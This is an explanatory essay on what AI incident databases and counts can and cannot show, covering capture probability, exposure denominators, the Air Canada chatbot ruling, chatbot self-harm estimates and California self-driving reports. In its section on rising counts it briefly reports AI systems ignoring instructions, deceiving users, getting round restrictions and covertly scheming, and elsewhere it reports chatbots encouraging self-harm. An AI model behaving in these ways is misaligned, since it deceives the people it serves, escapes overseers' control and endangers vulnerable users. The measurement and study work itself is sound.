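# What incident counts can and cannot show about deployed AI systems

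## What is an incident count, and how does a failure get into one?

An incident count is the number of incidents in a given record over a given period, such as the entries added to a public database of AI mishaps last year or the cases in a company's own log for the past quarter. Such counts matter because few people outside a company can watch its AI systems at work. Regulators, insurers, journalists and customers judge the systems by numbers instead, and the companies often do too. Older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine already collect accident reports. The editors of the AI Incident Database cite evidence that this improves safety from air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. For most kinds of AI harm, nobody outside the companies knows the equivalent of passenger miles, so the public has a count of incidents but can't calculate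 a rate.

### One wrong answer from an airline's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare retroactively, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia. Airline staff later told him that Air Canada did not allow this. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him damages. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* gives the amount as $650.88, essentially the difference between the two fares.

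The chatbot's answer was a *failure*, which is any occasion when a deployed system behaves in a way its operator or the law would count as wrong, whether or not anyone notices. It was also a failure if the chatbot told the same thing to a customer who never applied for the refund. An *incident* is a failure or harm that somebody has recognised and recorded under some definition. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on that definition as of July 2025. Their own working definition includes *near misses*, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

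Suppose a call-centre worker had corrected the chatbot before Moffatt paid. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) would probably count that as near harm if someone had documented it, because something outside the system prevented the harm. If the chatbot's own safeguard had caught the answer, the guide would usually exclude the event. It also usually treats a wrong answer that nobody relies on as a product error, not an incident.

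The airline's internal numbers are different. Suppose it runs a *monitor*, software (often itself a language model) that scans conversations for promises that conflict with company policy. Each conversation the monitor marks is a *flag*, a possible failure, and some flags will be false alarms. Suppose staff also check a random sample of 1,000 answers and find 12 wrong. That gives an *error rate* of 1.2%, which has a denominator but depends on what the checkers can recognise as wrong. Managers look at *dashboard indicators* such as response time, uptime, and the share of conversations that end without a human agent stepping in. A confident wrong answer improves that last indicator if the customer leaves satisfied.

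### Who counts, and what for

Most of the incident figures in the press come from two public collections. One is the AI Incident Database (AIID), where volunteers submit news articles, court filings and other documents, and human editors decide what becomes an entry. The editors look for a specific event, harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and an AI system without which that harm would probably not have happened in the same way. Thousands of complaints about a chatbot being offline do not qualify by themselves.

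The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news, and compare each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the collection. About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day, and the OECD says in one place that around 10 are kept and in another that 30 are.

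The AIID is much smaller than AIM. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. MIT's *Incident view* is another tally, but it uses a language model to classify the AIID's own reports, so any agreement with the AIID is not independent confirmation.

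Regulators keep their own files, but the laws behind them so far require only some companies to report only some events. Developers also keep counts, and they have the denominators that everyone else lacks. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This estimate measures what users express, and OpenAI reported separately how well its models responded. A company that only deploys another company's model, as an airline might, has records of complaints, refunds and whatever its monitor flags.

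According to Wei and Heim, incident counts can help improve systems so that past harms do not recur, spot new risks, check whether safety measures work, and estimate risks for insurance policies. When Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk, those in finance wanted trend data to argue for security reviews and to inform underwriting, campaigners wanted it to persuade decision-makers, and an EU policy adviser wanted it to help revise the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Most of the 42 had to rely on news alerts, personal contacts and ad hoc searches.

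### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass through to enter a public database: it must be detected, attributed, recorded, disclosed, captured by the database, and within the database's scope.

The chatbot's error in Moffatt's case was *detected* because a member of staff contradicted it. Many wrong answers are never contradicted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when a rate limit blocks the lookup. The customer receives a plausible but worse answer and has nothing to compare it with.

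The next step is *attribution*, in which somebody concludes that an AI system caused the harm. Moffatt knew that a chatbot had misled him, but McMillan's *A Word of Caution* says the ruling does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. If a model rejects a customer's refund claim and the letter is signed with the airline's name, the customer may never suspect that a model was involved.

*Recording* requires that evidence of the failure exist and survive. Customers may close the chat window without saving the conversation, and companies may log too little. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) add in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that somebody may deliberately destroy or corrupt the logs, so even a legal duty to report would leave gaps. *Disclosure* then requires the record to reach someone willing to report it. Moffatt went to a tribunal over a sum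 that many people would not have pursued, and the tribunal ruled in February 2024, fifteen months after the booking. If the airline had quietly refunded him, the record would probably have stayed in its complaints file.

*Capture* depends on how each database gathers its material. AIM draws on news reports, so it would miss a court ruling that no outlet covers; the OECD lists court rulings among the sources it still plans to add. The AIID relies on volunteers to notice incidents. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 4,932 came from 123 named people. Incidents can also be added years after they are reported. In September 2026, the newest entries on the AIID's front page included one based on a Kansas television station's October 2022 report about a police lieutenant arrested for using licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife. Counting entries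 by the date they were added would place that case four years too late.

Finally, the failure must fall within the database's *scope*. The AIID's editors accept financial loss as a harm, so an overpaid fare could count. AIM's list covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of certain rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Whether $650.88 counts as harm to property depends on the classifier. Inclusion in either database would also depend on whether the chatbot was AI, which McMillan's lawyers wanted to know too.

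The chance that a failure gets through all six steps is its *capture probability*. It is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the failure passed the one before. If four in five failures passed each step, about 26% would reach the database; if half did, fewer than 2% would. Because the chances are multiplied, a change in any one of them changes the count by the same proportion. If journalists became twice as likely to report chatbot errors, for example, the count of chatbot errors would double even if the chatbots stayed the same.

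Some kinds of harm are far more likely than others to enter an incident count. Mengesha and colleagues consider acute, dramatic and plainly AI-related events the most likely to be recorded, especially when they affect vocal English speakers with resources. Examples are an American chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral and a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. Cases that surface through litigation, as Moffatt's did, have a moderate chance. They consider slow, diffuse harm the least likely to be recorded. Their example is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that marks down residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Atherton and McGregor give a similar warning about their own database and add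 that it may under-represent harms that occur through ordinary administration.

### The identity behind every count

Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count mixes together how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how readily anyone reports the harm. As an equation:

**expected count = exposure × failure rate × capture probability**

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for a failure, such as conversations, decisions or miles driven. The *failure rate* is failures divided by exposure. Chance pushes any actual count above or below the expected count.

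Take an assistant with invented but plausible numbers over two years.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × ½ |
| Failures | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Capture probability | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Expected count | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

The incident count triples, from 10 to 30, while the risk in each use halves. Total failures still rise from 100 to 150 because people use the assistant so much more. A customer deciding whether to trust the next answer should care about the halved rate, while an official who has to find money for redress needs to know about the extra 50 failures. Neither can work out the figure they need from the incident counts alone. The same counts would come from an assistant whose use and press coverage stayed flat while its failure rate tripled, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in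 10,000. Because the count depends on exposure, failure rate and capture probability, an analyst who wants the failure rate has to find the other two somewhere else. Atherton and McGregor therefore ask researchers not to present the AIID's counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure and a clear account of coverage bias.

The identity also has to hold separately for each kind of failure, since each has its own capture probability. Suppose the airline's assistant misstates the refund rules 1,000 times in a year and insults a customer 10 times. If one in 1,000 misstatements and one in two insults reach the record, it will contain one refund error and five insults. Someone reading it would conclude that the assistant's main problem is insulting customers.

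### What a single entry stands for

Failures and entries often do not match one to one. The AIID's editors attach every report about the same event to one entry, so a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry does not add to the total. They may also treat a coordinated campaign as a single incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. Many of the families' children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The database records the scandal as one entry, Incident 101. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the harm to each family could also be treated as a separate incident, and they see a tension between the two approaches that no editing rule removes.

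AIM tends to err the other way, by splitting one event into several. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. A dispute like Moffatt's could produce several entries, because newspapers might cover the ruling and then return to it weeks later in pieces about chatbots and liability.

Near misses also make it less clear what an incident count measures. In one early round of coding, the AI Incident Database had 41 incidents under "harm caused", 15 under "near miss" and 44 marked as unclear. AIM separates hazards from incidents, but the combined total of 14,530 includes events that might have happened as well as those that did.

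The number of entries can differ greatly from the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among users in the United States. For 2025, a language model found 12 matching entries in the AIID and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the entries concerned individual people and three were reports of safety tests. Almost the whole total came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about its users and the other on a survey of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. A search of AIM for the same year returned 77 matches. After the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories, three cases remained, with four people harmed.

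## Does a rising count mean that AI is becoming more dangerous?

The main public counts of AI incidents are rising, but the rise alone does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. People use AI far more than they did two years ago, and journalists and users pay more attention when it goes wrong. Researchers who try to correct for use tend to find that harm per use is falling while total harm is rising. But they have little data, and the most detailed estimate depends almost entirely on one assumption about how chatbots answer people in distress.

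### Three rising series

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford University figures cited in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. AI use probably grew faster. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million in January 2025 to around 850 million that December, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. But ChatGPT's user count is the wrong denominator for incidents involving deepfake scams or facial recognition. Nobody knows what share of failures the database records, either. If that share rose from 10% to 15.5%, better coverage would account for the whole increase.

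The effect of reporting delay depends on whether the yearly totals count incidents by when they happened or by when an editor added them. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 109 entries that the database added between February and April 2026. Some concerned recent events, but Atherton and others also searched for incidents they had missed, concentrating on Balkan and other south-eastern European news. If the totals go by when an event happened, delay can't explain the rise, because 2024 had a year longer to collect late entries than 2025 did. The true increase would then be larger than 55%. If the totals go by when an editor added the entry, a burst of searching through old news could produce an increase by itself. A fair comparison would use the 2024 total as of early 2025 and the 2025 total as of early 2026, with the same search effort in both years.

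A single total also hides changes in the types of incident reported. According to TIME, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's conversations with chatbots rose. Discrimination may have become rarer, or the press may have covered it less. The number of entries can also exaggerate or understate a danger. TIME cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, a scale that a count of news events doesn't measure.

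The OECD's automated monitor, AIM, shows a similar climb. Help Net Security reports 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026 and an average above 300 over the preceding months. AIM works from news articles, so more news about AI means more entries. The OECD therefore also calculates incidents as a share of all the AI-related news events it detects. According to the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", but in a January talk at an AI conference, the OECD (2026) called the share stable.

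Dividing incident counts by total AI news coverage corrects for general attention to AI, but not for how much AI is used. Suppose that the press covers 1,000 AI events in one month, 100 of them incidents, and a year later covers 3,000, 270 of them incidents. The share falls from 10% to 9%, but that could be because the press ran more stories about share prices and product launches. Readers would still not know whether use had grown more or less than the 2.7-fold rise in incidents. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes gain share, some lose it and others come and go. These changes help show what the press focuses on, but a theme can lose share while the harm behind it grows.

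The kinds of stories AIM logs also limit what its total can show about danger. Its entries for a single day included an Israeli company's new cruise missile, a $30 million funding round for a maker of drone software, and two overlapping stories about suspected cheating with smart glasses in a South Korean accountancy exam. AIM labelled all four as hazards, in line with its rules. A week with more news about defence start-ups can therefore raise the combined total.

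The steepest recent rise comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. It searches the social network X for cases in which an AI system ignored instructions, deceived its user or got round a restriction. It found 306 in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to the Chinese news portal Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). If the Observatory's total of 1,664 cases so far in 2026 runs to the end of July, the months from January to May averaged 240. June was then 34% below that average and July 28% above it, so much of the near doubling that newspapers reported came from an unusually low June. However, InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says the Observatory called the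 last two months its highest ever, which fits with a low June only if those months are July and August.

Reporting delay matters little here, since people tend to post screenshots soon after the event. Attention matters more, and the Centre's researchers have tried to measure it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026 for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the user or developer) and related behaviour. After merging posts about the same event, they found 698 cases that scored at least 5 out of 9 on their scale of evidence. The monthly number of cases grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold.

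If attention alone had driven the increase, the two figures should have been closer. Dividing one by the other gives about 2.9 times as many cases per post about scheming, which is better evidence of a real increase than a raw count. But it isn't a failure rate, because the number of posts about scheming measures how much people discuss it, not how much they use AI. A programmer who gives an AI agent twice as many tasks may post no more than before until one of them goes wrong. According to InternetUA, the Observatory warns that the spread of AI tools and people's willingness to post affect its figures.

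News of a rise in one count can also add an incident to another. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an AIM entry about the Observatory's July figures.

### What to divide by

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that the lack of exposure figures is the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He notes that an estimated 99% of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, yet nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. He treats driverless cars as the one field where the problem hardly exists, because companies can count miles. Even there, Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate the total mileage.

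Healthcare is Santoro's hardest case because there are several possible units to count. One is the *model output*, meaning every risk score, prediction or alert, whether or not a clinician sees it. A single hospital stay can generate hundreds of outputs, and current hospital systems can't trace which ones contributed to a patient's outcome. Another is the *AI-assisted decision*, in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Most electronic health records don't mark these decisions, but better logging could fix that. The *patient encounter* is the broadest unit and covers any visit during which an AI system was active. It is the easiest to estimate, but it counts a visit in which AI tidied the notes the same as one in which AI suggested the diagnosis.

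The choice of denominator can change the direction of the trend as well as the size of the rate. Suppose a hospital links 30 adverse events to AI in one year and 36 in the next. In the second year it treats more patients and starts running a risk score in the background for every patient on the wards, but clinicians respond to the same number of recommendations as before. The rate per recommendation they respond to rises, even though the rate per patient or per AI output could fall.

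| Denominator | Year one | Year two | Rate in year one | Rate in year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 30 per million | 18 per million | −40% |
| AI-assisted decisions | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10 per 10,000 | 12 per 10,000 | +20% |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30 per 10,000 | 30 per 10,000 | 0% |

The hospital could truthfully report that AI had become safer, more dangerous or neither. The rate per output improved only because the hospital produced a million more scores, most of which no one read. Assisted decisions come closest to the moment when AI affects care, but they leave out an important kind of failure, in which a model misses a tumour and raises no alert, so the clinician has no recommendation to respond to. Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate of bad outcomes per assisted decision would not show that AI caused them.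 Showing that would require a comparison with unassisted care. He also wants rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status, since a good average can hide bad outcomes for one group.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to find a denominator for the most advanced AI systems as a whole. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and insurers would like an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The researchers built an incident index from four indicators: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's published enforcement figures, and Anthropic's. They compared it with a usage index based on user numbers, messages, computation and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

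The direction held in 44 of the 45 versions in which the researchers dropped one or two of the data sources. A single odd series is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but this check would not reveal a fault shared by most of the series. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of failures as AI becomes routine and less newsworthy. If the share of failures captured by the whole incident index fell to a fifth of its 2023 level, the apparent improvement would disappear. Their usage index also has problems, because newer models can use far more computation on one question for a small gain in quality.

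Their only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by about 12%, while the composite ratio fell by an average of 56% a year. A company that spends more on looking for abuse finds more of it, so moderation figures may understate the real improvement.

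### From a question to a classification

A single ratio for all of AI averages together deepfakes, hallucinated legal cases and harmful advice. Mengesha and colleagues instead ask one narrow question at a time, in a format they call SORT. The analyst specifies a *subject*, an *opportunity* for harm, a *risk event* to count and a *timeframe*. For the airline chatbot that misinformed Jake Moffatt, the question might be, "In a calendar year, in how many conversations about refunds does the chatbot misstate the policy to a customer?" To write the question, the analyst has to decide, before seeing any data, whether to count conversations, customers or lost dollars.

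The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for two consecutive periods and grades the evidence for each. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a crash register. Tier 2 is an estimate that combines partial sources, with incident databases supplying a minimum for harm. Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts, used when no public figures support even a rough estimate. Tier 4 means the analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The weaker of the two grades determines the confidence in the answer. When searching incident databases, the researchers leave a gap of three months after a period ends so that late reports can arrive. This helps with slow news coverage but not with entries that appear years later.

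If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per exposure is rising. Combining that trend with the trend in exposure gives four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

An "escalating" harm calls for urgent attention. A "concentrating" harm affects fewer people but more severely, so measures should target that group. "Mitigating" is the label most likely to mislead, because it suggests that the problem is shrinking when total harm can be growing quickly, as Mengesha and colleagues warn. They take the label to suggest that existing safeguards are working, but the rate could also be falling because new users ask easier questions.

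Since the four estimates are rough, the analyst also checks how easily the classification could be wrong. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of sets of possible values and classifies each set. Trends of less than about 5% in either direction count as flat and are unclassifiable.

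The data on cyberattacks against large financial firms were too incomplete to establish a trend. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how many of these firms, defined as having at least 1,000 employees, suffer a data breach after an attack that uses AI. In Verizon's yearly reports on data breaches, the number recorded at large financial firms fell from 117 in one period to 50 in the next. But breaches across financial firms of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300, and for most of these the firm's size was unknown. No source gave the number of attempted attacks. The researchers therefore left the question unclassified.

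### Chatbots and self-harm

The most developed example concerns conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They count such an answer as a harm regardless of what the person did afterwards.

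No direct measurement exists, so the figure is a Tier 2 estimate. It starts with the number of ChatGPT users worldwide, adjusts for other chatbots' share of web traffic, and takes 18% of the total as American. It then applies OpenAI's estimate that around 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The assumed share of undesired answers is based on OpenAI's tests of successive models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. That share is roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

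Over the full years, the estimated number of conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, while the number of bad answers grew by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Bad answers per conversation therefore fell to about 0.56 of their former level. The paper gives a similar result, 0.55, but prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7. The classification is "mitigating", with medium confidence and a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

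The 58.6% weight on "mitigating" is lower than the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation, because the method deliberately marks down results whose direction is uncertain. With the same inputs, the paper's formulas give "mitigating" in about 82% of draws and "escalating" in about 14%. The method then limits the total weight of the four trajectories to roughly the gap between those two figures and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% figure also depends heavily on the researchers' guess that both harm estimates were uncertain by a factor of 2. With a factor of 3, the formulas give "mitigating" only about 39%, and "unclassifiable" gets the largest weight, at about 49%.

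A more serious problem is that the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers, so when they divide harm by exposure, most of the inputs cancel out. The number of users, the American portion and the 0.15% affect the result only by changing how much weight each month receives. The result is the share of bad answers averaged over the year, which was 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's own test result applied to every chatbot.

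OpenAI's tests used conversations that it described as challenging. A model that gives a bad answer in 60% of difficult cases presumably does better when somebody plainly says they are suicidal and asks for help, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million bad answers could easily be several times too high. Using difficult conversations affects the estimated fall in the rate less, but could still exaggerate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in ten is difficult, and that older models answered badly in 60% of those and 2% of the rest. Their overall rate would be 7.8%. If newer models answer badly in 8% of the difficult conversations and still in 2% of the others, their overall rate is 2.6%. That is a third of the old rate, whereas the tests alone suggest a fall to less than a seventh. In this example, the overall rate could have risen only if the rate of bad answers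 in ordinary conversations had almost quadrupled. It is therefore fairly safe to say that ChatGPT improved per conversation, but the tests don't show by how much.

The claim that total harm rose is weaker. With three times as many conversations, total harm rises unless the rate of harm falls below a third of its former level. The estimate of 0.56 times the former rate is above a third, but it relies on a test of unusual cases, so the margin is too small to be confident that total harm rose.

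Other assumptions matter more for people who are not typical users. Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's figures to all chatbots, even though OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so any resulting error grew. Google had not released comparable data for Gemini. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps designed to agree with them, and some followed thousands of messages. A count that treats every conversation alike would barely change if conversations like these got worse. OpenAI also published no results for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% figure for early 2024 was extrapolated backwards.

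Annual totals also conceal what happened within 2025. Using the researchers' own inputs, and assuming one conversation per affected user per week, the weekly figures at either end of the two years look like this:

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US weekly chatbot users | 34 million | 243 million |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share of bad answers | 60% | 8% |
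| Bad answers per week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

On these assumptions, the number of bad answers grew with use until July 2025, then dropped sharply as OpenAI changed its models. By December, there were slightly fewer each week than at the start of 2024, despite seven times as many users. Comparing annual totals would therefore suggest that harm is growing, even though the last quarter's figures suggest that it has fallen. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period.

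The incident databases would have given a very different picture. For 2024, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries, each about one person's suicide, so its harm count was 2. For 2025, the count was between 10,014 and 110,025, at least 5,000 times higher. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite stories, which describe a pattern across many users instead of one event. In AIM, matches rose from 8 to 77, but without duplicates and composite stories, the number of people harmed rose only from 1 to 4.

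Mengesha and colleagues say that the database counts at least point in the same direction as their main estimate, but this is weak support. Their own procedure is to abstain when either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. The sources also overlap, because both the 0.15% in the main estimate and one of the two stories that inflated the database count come from OpenAI's disclosures.

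### When a bias cancels out

The best argument for using such imperfect data is that it can show a trend correctly even when every number is wrong. If a database records 2% of failures in each of two years, and failures double, its count will tend to double too. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this in defending classifications over absolute estimates, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. The argument is sound and explains why OpenAI's test results may be good evidence of improvement even if they greatly exaggerate how often its models fail.

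Comparing counts over time cancels out a reporting bias only if the bias stays constant. If the bias changes by as much as the count does, it can explain the whole trend. A 28% increase in people's willingness to post would account for all of the Observatory's rise in July over its January-to-May average. A 55% increase in the share of failures caught would account for all of the AI Incident Database's growth between 2024 and 2025. Changes of that size are plausible when editors start searching another region's news, when a lawsuit puts chatbots and suicide on the front page, or when a company hires more people to look for abuse. Bias can also change in the other direction and lower the count, for example when a kind of failure becomes so common that it stops being news.

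In the self-harm estimate, the fall in harm per conversation would disappear if OpenAI's tests overstated the frequency of bad answers 1.8 times as much in 2024 as in 2025. That could happen if OpenAI had fixed mainly the difficult cases its tests cover. Checking this would require assessing a random sample of real conversations from both years by the same standard, and only the companies that run the chatbots have those conversations.

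## How many failures never reach the record, and do reporting laws help?

Nobody knows what share of AI failures reaches a public record. Researchers have been able to check one field, self-driving cars in California, where the monthly count in the AI Incident Database had almost no relation to the number of collisions that companies were legally required to report. California's collision rule shows that mandatory reporting can produce good data. But the newer AI laws require reports only of severe events, mostly from a few large companies, and the best-known AI security breach of 2026 fell below California's reporting threshold.

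### A check against compulsory reports

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their total autonomous miles once a year, or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to check the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose founder, Sean McGregor, co-wrote the paper. If the AIID caught a steady share of collisions, its monthly count should rise and fall with the DMV's.

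The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, although its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The AIID recorded between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the DMV received as many as 22 collision reports in a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they move together perfectly. Shifting one series to allow for slow news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result. A fixed shift is only a rough correction because the delays varied widely. They averaged 170 days, but the researchers' fitted model implies that about half the reports arrived within 17 days.

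Abraham and colleagues also borrowed a scheme from epidemiology that sorts each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated" (common but under control). The phase depends on how high the count is compared with that series' own average and on whether it is rising. When they applied the same rules to both series, the phases matched in 15.3% of months. Given how often each phase appeared, luck alone would produce a match in 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses the agreement beyond luck as a share of the most there could be:

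**kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The AIID had no self-driving incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the phases could not match in those months because the DMV received at least one collision report every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched only 13 times.

The AIID counts also missed most of the turning points in the DMV series. An algorithm for detecting lasting shifts found five in the DMV series and three in the AIID's, and only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The DMV's other shifts came in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. Abraham and colleagues think these probably reflect both changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company. The AIID does include the October 2023 event that led to Cruise's exit, in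 which one of its cars reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian, but the count weights all entries equally, regardless of their importance.

Some of the mismatch has causes other than uneven coverage. The AIID's self-driving entries include a few from outside California and some about Teslas under human supervision, and the researchers describe removing these only in a later exercise. Small numbers also weaken any correlation. Suppose the DMV received an average of 10 reports a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the AIID captured each one with a constant probability of 7%. The expected correlation would be only about 0.4, because chance would largely determine which months had any entries. The observed 0.123 is therefore weaker evidence of uneven coverage than it seems, but with 85 months of data, chance would rarely reduce a true correlation of 0.4 that far. The share of collisions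 that the AIID captures has probably changed from month to month, which makes its trends unreliable, but the test doesn't show how large that share is.

Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by autonomous miles for the four years in which they had mileage data. The raw count was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They conclude that growth in driving, not growing danger, explains the number of incidents. But the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had stayed the same, a slope at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time. The data therefore don't establish that the cars became safer per mile, though they give no sign of increased danger.

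The researchers argue that the AIID is still useful to experts who read its entries instead of counting them. Using only the AIID and their knowledge of the industry, they identified three changes in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and Cruise's departure after October 2023. The DMV series shifts six months before the second date and two months before the third. The algorithm had found neither shift in the AIID's counts.

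This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the expert readers were the researchers themselves, who already knew the industry's history. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so they took more incidents to mean more driving. They acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in risk. A regulator can't use the same approach to check whether a software update has made cars more dangerous, because it relies on assuming that this rarely happens.

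### What older reporting systems catch

Chatbots and AI agents have no equivalent of the DMV's register, so the best clues about under-reporting come from other industries. Some have high reporting rates. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%.

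A bird strike is much easier to notice than a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund. The strike often leaves a dent or a carcass, and the pilot, the mechanic and the controller can each report it, whereas the customer is often the only witness to the chatbot's mistake.

Hospitals face a similar difficulty, because patients and staff can mistake harm from treatment for the course of an illness. Wei and Heim describe an emergency-room study in which clinicians' reports were the most useful for finding new incidents, but reports from patients, families and risk managers also helped. Hospitals can also have reviewers check a random sample of patient records for harm, reported or not. An AI company could do the same with conversations, then check how many of the failures reviewers find are already in its incident log. That share would be a direct estimate of the probability that a failure reaches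 the log.

Companies seldom publicise their own incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed even the general type of risk, either before the incident or in its next regular filing.

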